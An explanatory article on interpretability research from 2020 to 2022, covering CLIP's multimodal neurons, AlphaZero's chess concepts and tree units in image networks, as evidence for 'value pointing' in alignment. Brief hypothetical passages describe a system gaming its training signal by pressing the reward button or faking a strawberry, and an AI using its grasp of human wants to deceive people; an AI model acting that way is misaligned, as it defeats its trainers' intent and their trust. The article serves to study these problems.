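# Human-interpretable concepts found inside trained networks, 2020–2022, as evidence for value pointing

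## What it means to aim an AI system at a concept it has learned

Value pointing is a proposed way of giving an AI system its objective, and comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Instead of writing out what people want in code, developers would take a model that has already learned a great deal about the world, find its concept of what people want, and make that concept the target. This depends on trained models containing concepts that people could recognise and locate. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found parts of several trained neural networks that matched human concepts. In the image model CLIP, they found a neuron that responds to Spider-Man, and in the game-playing network AlphaZero, they found signs of king safety, a concept chess players use. Some writers on alignment took this as evidence that a network might learn a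 concept of human values too. How far the findings support that conclusion depends a good deal on what "having a concept" means.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. In an image network, the first layer receives the pixels and the last gives an answer, such as "ski resort". Training sets the weights. Over a very large number of examples, an algorithm measures the error in the network's answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. No programmer decides what a neuron in the middle of the network will respond to.

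Suppose a layer has only three neurons. One responds mostly to leafy texture, one to upright shapes and one to smooth metal. Four photographs might produce these activations:

| Photograph | Leafy texture | Upright shapes | Smooth metal | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak in summer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Bare birch behind a parked car | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawn | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lamp post | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

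No single neuron here picks out the trees. The leaf neuron is most active for the lawn, the upright-shape neuron is most active for the lamp post, and the metal neuron is at zero for both the oak and the lawn. But the last column adds the leaf activation to three times the upright-shape activation and subtracts three times the metal activation. This sum is above 8 for both trees and below 8 for everything else. A weighted sum like this is called a direction, a term from geometry. If the three activations are coordinates, each photograph is a point in space, the weights (1, 3, −3) define an arrow, and the sum grows as a point lies further along the arrow. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a direction this way in *Zoom In*, a widely read essay on the inner workings of image networks, and count a single neuron as the special case in which every other weight is zero.

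Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so nobody finds directions by eye. Been Kim and colleagues gave a standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a direction for stripes, an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The arrow at right angles to that boundary is the direction for stripes. In the toy layer, the boundary is the plane on which the weighted sum equals 8.

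Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron represents a concept. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, reviewing the evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts but do not represent them in individual units. Newer work on language models gives neurons more support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break activations into more readable pieces.

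### Writing values down and pointing at them

The older approach to giving a machine good objectives was value specification, which meant writing down what people want in a form a machine can optimise. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) describes the aim as an explicit function whose judgements of outcomes match those of ordinary people fairly accurately. A machine acts as its programmers wrote it, and Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016) that what they formally specified could be a poor match for what they intended.

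An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the problem, shows how hard it is to spell out everything a person wants. Someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of a window grants the wish. If the wisher adds that she must survive, a rescue that leaves her horribly burned still qualifies, although the wisher cared about her health too. Each added condition still leaves out something else the wisher wanted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, compared the task to recognising cats. Writing a rule by hand that identifies cats in images is very difficult, but people can build a system that learns to identify them from examples, and perhaps a system could learn human intentions in the same way.

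A system that learns from examples may learn a different concept from the one its trainers intended. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital (an online reference work with many articles on alignment), illustrates this with a strawberry. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's camera, and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on it. The trainers want the system to learn "strawberry", but the presses also fit "things that make the second person believe there is a strawberry" and "anything that causes the button to go down". A system that has learned one of these other concepts might produce a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. More data may not help, because if the second person even once labels a scarf as a strawberry by mistake, "anything that causes the button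 to go down" fits the data better than "strawberry" does.

Part of the appeal of value pointing is that it might offer a way round this. If developers could find the model's concept of a strawberry separately from its concept of a button press, they could choose between the two, which the labels alone do not let them do. The strawberry example matters because most of what people care about is also out in the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth observes that human values concern high-level things like other people, trees and cars. They concern molecules only indirectly, and they do not concern sense data. A person wants a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. Some of the things people value may not exist. For example, a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts has a concept that probably refers to nothing.

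Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses an example to show that a system can predict something well without having a concept of it that someone can pick out. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about the trees and, with enough computing power, would predict the forest's future extremely well. But nothing in it would mark which molecules make up a tree, so anyone who wanted to use it to protect trees would have to supply that definition themselves. Similarly, a molecular simulation of some people would predict everything they chose to do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but an engineer who wanted to make those values an objective would have no obvious place to start.

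Wentworth was struck that neural networks seemed to do better than the simulation. The rule for reading "tree" off a network can be as short as looking at one neuron, one direction, or one channel (the activations that a single neuron in an image network produces across all positions in the picture). Wentworth calls this a simple embedding. In the toy layer above, it consists of three weights and a threshold. There is good evidence that real networks have something like it for trees. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found units matching trees both in a network that classifies scenes and in one that generates pictures, although nobody had taught either network what a tree is.

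### Four senses of having a concept

Saying that a network "has the concept of a tree" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about these findings do not always mean the same one.

The weakest claim is that someone can decode the concept from the network's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict from the activations whether the concept applies. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) states that its probes measure correlation, not causation. The probe may also compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. A powerful enough probe could presumably find the trees in the molecular simulation, which is one reason to keep probes simple, often no more than a weighted sum.

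A stronger claim is that a single unit tracks the concept. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars, with no label for airplanes. They compared each unit's most active image regions with 1,825 visual concepts and named the unit after its best match. Unit 150 best matched "airplane". On a separate collection of images, a threshold on this unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But a unit's name is only the closest concept on the researchers' list, and it can be a loose fit. Of all the image area that either unit 150 or the reference labels marked as airplane, only 9% was marked by both.

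A further claim is that the network uses the concept. Suppose the next layer of the toy network did not depend on the direction (1, 3, −3). A probe could still detect trees from that direction, but erasing it would not change the output. For this reason, Freiesleben counts a part of a model as representing a concept only if the part is active when the concept applies and removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who likewise requires that the system use the information to perform its task. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations or weights. Bau and colleagues intervened on a network that generates outdoor pictures of churches. When they switched off 20 tree units, more than half of the tree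 pixels disappeared, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. This result is hard to explain if the units merely correlated with trees.

A network may use a concept that no single unit tracks, because the concept is spread over many neurons. A unit may also track something that the rest of the network doesn't use.

In the last sense, the system pursues the concept, choosing its actions to make the concept true of the world. A system that pursued trees would act to have more of them or to keep existing ones standing. The church-drawing network uses its tree units but does not pursue trees. For values, this difference between using a concept and pursuing it matters most. Barnett quotes a MIRI passage observing that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the purpose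 but are unmoved by it. Similarly, an AI system could have an excellent concept of what people want and use it to predict or deceive them.

### The argument in outline

The argument that the findings were meant to support has four steps:

1. Neural networks learn many of the concepts that people use.
2. They learn them because those concepts are good summaries of the world, so many different kinds of learner would arrive at them.
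3. What people value is among the concepts that such a learner would acquire.
4. Developers can therefore aim a system's objective at that learned concept, without having to write it out by hand.

Findings about trees, airplanes and chess are direct evidence about the first step. They bear on the later steps only with further assumptions. The final step requires a system that pursues the concept, and no probe or labelled neuron can show that a system does this. Wentworth, who proposed a version of the argument, gave the whole approach only about a 10% chance of working in the short term. In his version, researchers might take the final step by inspecting the network to find the concept. Alternatively, they might train a second system on rough data about what people want, give it access to the first, and hope that it adopts the first system's concept of values as the easiest way to score well.

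Before 2020, even the first step would have surprised many people, because neural networks were usually seen as black boxes whose internal representations had little in common with human ideas. There was some evidence against this view, mostly from image classifiers. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, then asked online workers what the images that most strongly activated each unit had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to particular objects, though the training labels named only places. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the workers with a systematic comparison, and matched units to colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Some sceptics still held that networks respond mainly to texture and local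 patterns, and that researchers had misread the units that looked meaningful. Olah and colleagues noted that the field lacked clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate strongly with the object.

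## Neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and words

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that one neuron in CLIP, the company's image model, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". The photographs and the written word share a subject but almost no shapes, colours or textures, which makes such neurons hard to dismiss as texture detectors. The researchers called neurons that respond to a subject in all these forms "multimodal". They contrasted them with a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to writing.

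### How CLIP learns from captions

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 picture-text pairs for each. The list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its most searched articles, which presumably brought in many celebrities.

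CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the two lists when the picture and caption belong together and lower it when they don't. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Three captioned pictures give nine possible pairings, of which three are matching and six are mismatched. CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 captioned pictures, so each batch gave more than a billion pairings, nearly all of them mismatched.

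Radford's team had first tried to make the model predict each caption word for word. It learned slowly, because people write very different things about similar pictures. Matching whole captions to pictures was a much easier task, and it still taught the model a great deal. To classify a new picture, a user can run "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" through the text side of the model and see which one matches the picture better. CLIP used this method to equal the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. It did so without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 had learned from.

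Internet captions usually name the person, film, place or mood rather than list what is visible, and it is hard to caption a photograph of a politician's speech without knowing who is speaking. The image side can therefore match pictures to captions better if it learns topics. Suppose that thousands of captions mention Spider-Man. The text side gives them similar lists of numbers, whether they accompany a film still, a comic panel or a sign in a toy shop. The image side can then reduce its error by giving those pictures similar lists too, although they look nothing alike. The alternative, as Goh and colleagues observe, would be for the text side to stop representing topics. Learning to read also helps, since captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) credits such captions in its title with teaching CLIP this skill.

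The exact training task may not matter much for whether such neurons form. Goh's team also looked at an experimental version of CLIP trained to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed similar. Even joint training on pictures and text may be unnecessary. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes units in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, after researchers connected it to a separate vision network through a single added layer. One unit was most active for images containing water, and it made words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely in the model's output.

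### Similar cells in the human brain

Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP neurons to cells that neuroscientists had found in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly analysed the recordings and, in a later session, showed several new pictures of whatever had produced a response.

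The researchers recorded 993 units, each of which was a single neuron or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight responded to a person or object and also to the written name. The best known of the eight fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It fired when she was dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in the Catwoman costume. Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient's brain fired for both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera". This suggests that the unit responded to what the patient believed the building was, though the two buildings must also have looked alike to the patient.

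The 2005 researchers did not conclude that each cell stands for one thing. They had only about half an hour per session with a patient, so they could test only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. If such a short search found an image that made a cell fire, the cell probably responded to other things too. Some units did respond to more than one person. In a later experiment, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a cell fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

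CLIP and the human brain seem to form links between subjects differently. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for *Friends*, the television series she starred in, fires for her. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a human cell that fired for Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow but not for the rest of the cast. They take this as a sign that the human cells record associations from a person's own experience. Researchers have seen such a cell pick up a new association within hours, after showing the patient two unrelated things together. CLIP's associations come from captions written by millions of people and don't change after training ends.

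Researchers disagree about whether even the human cells respond to subjects or to appearances. Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some of them respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this, partly because the study showed each image only once and used a weak test for a response, and partly because the cells fired too late for ordinary visual processing. Quian Quiroga has a stake in the dispute because he led the 2005 work. Brain scans give the comparison with CLIP only modest support. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) compared several networks with scans of five people who had looked at 50 images. As a group, networks trained on more than one medium matched activity in the hippocampus, where many of the human cells are, better than networks trained only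 on images or only on text. But the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant by itself, and scans are too coarse to show single cells.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Researchers can test an artificial network for as long as they like, measuring any neuron's response to millions of pictures and making new pictures to show it. Goh's team examined the last convolutional layer on the image side, just before CLIP condenses the picture into a single list of numbers. They studied four models, focusing on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer.

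The team began with dataset examples, the pictures from a large collection that activate a neuron most. Two members, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, came across the Spider-Man neuron this way. Because dataset examples are real pictures, they contain a lot that may have nothing to do with the neuron, such as a skyline in a photograph of Spider-Man.

Feature visualisation avoids that problem by making a picture from scratch. An algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way increases the neuron's activation. But when a neuron responds to faces, logos and writing alike, the algorithm tends to draw all of them at once, which gives nonsense, or to draw just one of them. Goh's team therefore devised a way to steer it towards a theme. For the theme of faces, they trained a probe on an earlier layer to separate pictures of faces from ordinary pictures, and then looked for the image *x* that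 maximised

*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w*ᵀ(*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, *f* turns that list into the neuron's activation, and *w* holds the probe's weights. The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, ∇*f* measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term is therefore large when the probe associates the earlier activations that drive the neuron with faces. For the neurons that respond to emotions, the face theme produced images of smiles, tears and wide-eyed shock.

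To test whether a neuron responded to writing, the team rendered English words as images, fed them to the image side and listed the words that activated the neuron most. They also used these lists to roughly count the neurons that responded to geography. In RN50x4, the top five words were all geographical for 64 neurons. After allowing for neurons with less obvious words, such as "hockey" for Canada, the team estimated that about 4% of the layer responded mainly to regions of the world.

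All these methods concentrate on what activates a neuron most, and strong activations are rare. For a few neurons, the team also examined the rest of the range. They measured each neuron's weighted sum before the function that turns negative sums into zero, so values could be negative. They divided the full range into equal intervals and collected the same number of pictures for each. Filling the intervals at the ends took millions of pictures. A person then sorted the collected pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for these studies.

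The labelling sometimes changed the interpretation of a neuron. One neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, come mostly from pictures of people of African descent. The strongest activations alone would therefore suggest that it only detects African countries. The authors' explanation is that nearly every picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag gives strong evidence but seldom appears.

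### The Trump neuron

The team studied the Donald Trump neuron most closely. It responds to Trump in many settings, to caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The researchers collected and labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. They measured activations in standard deviations from zero because a neuron's raw numbers have no natural scale. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. Activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, in which a value that high would practically never occur.

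This figure shows that a very strong activation nearly always means Trump. It does not show how often a picture of Trump produces a strong activation, because any Trump pictures that failed to do so would be lost among the huge number of pictures with activations near zero. A second experiment helps by starting from people instead of activations. The team searched Google Images for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed pictures without a clear view of the face, and found the median activation for each person. Photographs of Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, activated the neuron, though less than those of Trump. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr gave negative values. The setting cannot easily explain these differences, because every search was for a speaker at a microphone.

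While labelling, the researchers noticed that pictures about black and gay rights kept producing strongly negative activations. The set had only four such pictures, so they collected twenty more, taking the top ten results each for "black rights" and "gay rights" without first checking the activations. Most of these fell between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were consistently at −4 or lower. An image of black teenagers raising their fists, a less specific symbol, was at −2.5.

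The neuron's response seems to track how closely people associate a picture with Trump. Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations with the person as the tallest peak. Who gets a neuron depends partly on chance and partly on how often the person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. The data was from 2019, and the team thought 2016 data would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

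### Families of neurons

The team sorted the neurons by hand into families and chose a label for each neuron after looking at hundreds of the pictures that activated it. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged about three-quarters to be interpretable. Some of the families are:

| Family | What activates its neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Regions | Place names, architecture, clothing, local writing, faces of the most common ethnicity, and the region's position on an unlabelled world map |
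| People | Photographs, drawings and names of a public figure, and more weakly of their associates |
| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language, drawings and words |
| Fictional universes | Characters and ideas from one set of stories |
| Art styles | The way someone drew, rendered or photographed an image |
| Colours | Objects of one colour and related words; the yellow neuron responds to the word "banana" |
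| Counting | Repeated copies of a person or thing, according to their number |
| Typography | Strings of letters such as "-ing", whatever the word means |

Some neurons responded to things the researchers did not know about. When they ran feature visualisation on a neuron for South Africa, the image contained the text "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama. A neuron that responds to the English "Thank you" also responds to the French, German and Spanish equivalents, but the researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activated only the neurons for the matching regions. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found multimodal neurons for colour in layers before the last one.

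Goh's team then trained a simple classifier to label ImageNet photographs using, on average, three neurons for each class. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of the pictures. This is poor by modern standards, but five random guesses would succeed 0.5% of the time. A bird neuron counted in favour of magpies, jays and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron in favour of violins and banjos.

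The researchers were surprised that the neurons roughly reproduced ImageNet's hierarchy, in which a labrador is a dog and a dog is a mammal, because nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy. But ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and Radford's team had searched for captions containing WordNet's words when they gathered CLIP's training data. The researchers also added the classifier themselves. It shows that someone can decode the classes from a handful of neurons, and decodability is the weakest of the four senses of having a concept.

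### How neurons combine to represent emotions

The work on emotions used CLIP's own weights. English has many more words for feelings than the image side has emotion neurons, and yet CLIP can match faces to words like "jealous". To find out how, Goh and colleagues used a simplified formula for the match between a picture and a caption:

match = *x*ᵀ*Wt* / (|*x*| |*t*|)

In this formula, *x* is the list of activations in the last layer of the image side, *t* is the text side's list for the caption, *W* is a table of weights that CLIP learned in training, and |*x*| and |*t*| are the lengths of *x* and *t* as vectors. For a fixed caption, *Wt* lists how much each image neuron contributes to a picture's match with that caption. The team calculated these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", then looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others.

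The results expressed each emotion word as a sum of neurons. "Jealous" was success plus grumpy, "bored" was relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" was a soft smile plus a heart minus sick. "Powerful" included a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" included a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. The published sums are tidier than the raw results because the researchers removed some neurons by hand. To check each sum, they raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This small intervention is better evidence that CLIP uses these neurons than a list of the pictures that activate them most.

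The team also reduced the weights for a long list of emotion words to a few factors. With two factors, the result was roughly the two axes psychologists often use for mood, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. With seven, it came close to a standard list of basic emotions, except that affection replaced disgust. These patterns may owe as much to how English speakers use the words as to anything CLIP learned from faces, because the weights are the text encoder's output multiplied by a fixed matrix.

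The emotion neurons come closer than anything else in CLIP to the things people value. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". Goh and colleagues caution that it responds to cues and need not reflect what anyone in the picture feels. A forced smile would presumably activate it just as a real one would.

### Prejudices among the learned associations

CLIP learned its topics from captions, so it also learned people's prejudices. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". An immigration neuron responds to Latin America. OpenAI also reported, when it announced the findings, a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

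The team compared words using the whole layer to check that the link between terrorism and Islam was not a quirk of one neuron. They fed in an image of each word, recorded all the activations, and subtracted the average for images of 10,000 English words. Any two images of black letters on a white background produce similar activations, so the cosine similarity of about 0.98 between "terrorism" and "Muslim" before the subtraction means very little. After the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest for any word that did not contain "terror".

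The emotion sums contained similar associations. A neuron for overweight people contributed to "confident", one for Asian culture to "pressured", and one for LGBT subjects to "accepted". These weights directly affect how well a picture matches a caption, so they can influence what CLIP does.

Later research found similar prejudices in how models of this type behave. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them, including OpenAI's CLIP, on face photographs balanced by race and gender. The researchers used 374 words that might carry a prejudice and looked at which faces the models returned for each. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The photographs showed only faces, so nothing else in them could have suggested the word. The researchers found the same stereotypes in a large public collection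 of captioned images that other developers had used to train such models. They also found that correcting a model for gender bias could make its racial bias worse.

A concept learned from captions gets its boundaries from what people mention together, including associations that many of them would reject if asked. This matters for value pointing because a concept of fairness or decency learned this way might include similar associations, which would not be obvious from its strongest examples.

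### Topic features and subjects without a neuron

Neuroscientists sometimes call the human cells "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues thought the term would encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. They preferred to think of these as a visual version of topic features, which language models use to group words that appear in similar contexts. A Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast, and the Hitler neuron responds weakly to German food. A high threshold removes most of these extra responses, as the figures for the Trump neuron show, but it must also exclude some genuine pictures of the subject. A written word can activate many of these neurons as effectively as the thing it names, so a handwritten label can make CLIP misclassify an object.

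Later studies complicate the idea that one neuron carries one subject. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined transformer-based versions of CLIP. They found that many neurons encode the same concept, and that a single neuron often corresponds to several concepts. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to the kind of network that Goh's team had studied. They traced how each neuron in the last layer affects the output through several parallel routes, known as attention heads. When they replaced each neuron's total effect with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they did the same for each combination of a neuron and a head, accuracy did not fall. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to butterflies, but its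 effect through one head is greatest for clothing with butterflies on it. Someone using the butterfly neuron as a target would have to decide which of its effects they meant.

Most subjects have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons, often related ones. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. These combinations may still be directions, in which case they would count as simple embeddings in Wentworth's sense. OpenAI's researchers had less success with San Francisco. When they tried their own photographs, CLIP could often tell that a picture came from the city, and sometimes even which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They also tried to break the city down into simpler parts, such as "California" and "city", without much success. They believed that the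 information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction and perhaps in some more complicated form.

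## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

CLIP learned from captions people had written, so its neurons, perhaps unsurprisingly, follow the topics people write about. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a harder test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and Google that included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its network for concepts that chess players use and found many. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a later paper on chess networks, calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test because human training data cannot explain any human concepts inside it.

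AlphaZero's strength also makes it a good place to check whether networks drop human concepts once they surpass human players. McGrath's team pointed out that none of the networks in their earlier examples performed better than people. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go above human level when its network is combined with a search program.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore promising lines of play several moves deep. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, which is why self-play works as training. The network starts with random weights. AlphaZero plays itself, running 800 simulations before each move, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves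 that the search preferred and the results of the games. A better network then makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. McGrath's team continued this for a million training steps.

People still influenced what the network learned. Chess is a human invention, and the network receives the board as a stack of grids, with separate grids for each type of piece on each side, so it didn't have to discover that bishops and knights are different pieces. But nothing in the input shows that a queen is worth more than a pawn, or that an exposed king is a problem.

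The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 per layer. The researchers studied the network without the search, so their findings are about its initial evaluation of a position. The move the network ranks highest is not always the one AlphaZero would play after searching.

### Turning chess concepts into numbers

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that gives every position a number. The bishop pair is a simple example. A bishop never leaves the colour of square it starts on, and players like to have one bishop on each colour. The function is:

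*c*(position) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Many of the more complicated functions came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading chess program. Its programmers had written the rules for scoring a position by hand, with separate terms for things like king safety. The researchers used 93 functions from Stockfish, many of them variants of the same term for White, Black or different phases of the game, and wrote 116 of their own. Stockfish 8 has no newer equivalent. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and its developers removed the handwritten evaluation in 2023.

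| Concept | What the function measures |
| --- | --- |
| In check | Whether the opponent is attacking the king of the player to move |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if the player to move had to pass |
| Material | The pieces each side has, weighted by their value |
| Mobility | How many squares each side's pieces attack |
| King safety | The enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
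| Threats | Attacks on pieces, such as undefended ones |
| Total score | Stockfish's overall judgement of who is better, and by how much |

The positions came from 100,000 games chosen at random from the ChessBase archive of human play. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train the probe for each concept. For concepts with a range of values, they kept 30,000 more to tune the probe and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they made sure the answer was yes in half the positions.

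Each probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the constant).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which is why the researchers call the probes sparse. It also keeps the probes too simple to compute much about chess on their own. The team fitted a new probe for each concept and layer at many checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved at different stages of training. They could then plot which concepts became readable, when in training, and in which layers.

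### Scoring the probes

For concepts with a range of values, the score was the coefficient of determination, *r*²:

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

Here *c* is the true value of the concept in a test position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average true value. Suppose that Stockfish's total score in four positions is 3, 1, −1 and −3, which gives an average of 0:

| Position | True score (*c*) | Prediction (*g*) | (*c* − *g*)² | (*c* − *c̄*)² |
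| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 20 |

The score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always predicted the average would score 0. This probe's squared error is three-quarters lower than that baseline's, although it badly underestimates the advantage in position A. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy similarly, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

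As one control, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to the raw input, because some concepts, such as the number of pieces, are easy to read from the board without the network. As another, they fitted probes to predict random numbers, to check whether a probe using 16,384 activations could fit anything. These probes scored zero everywhere. In the version published in 2022, they also compared the trained network with one that still had its random starting weights, because an untrained network transforms the input in thousands of ways, some of which might make a concept easier to read by luck. Many concepts scored low both on the raw input and in the untrained network, so their higher scores in the trained network must have come from training.

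A rising score shows that the network has put information about the position into a form that can be read with a weighted sum. The network hasn't added information, since no layer can contain more about a position than the board itself. But information can be present and still unreadable, as in an encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original although nobody can see what is in it.

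### What the probes found

Probes for Stockfish's total score did very badly before 16,000 training steps, but by 64,000 steps they reached an *r*² above 0.75 from about the tenth layer onwards. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero discovered the standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. In the trained network, probe scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

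Some more specific concepts were also easy to decode, such as whether the opponent can capture the player's queen. The score for mate threats kept rising through the whole network. A mate threat depends on what the opponent could do next, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even without the search.

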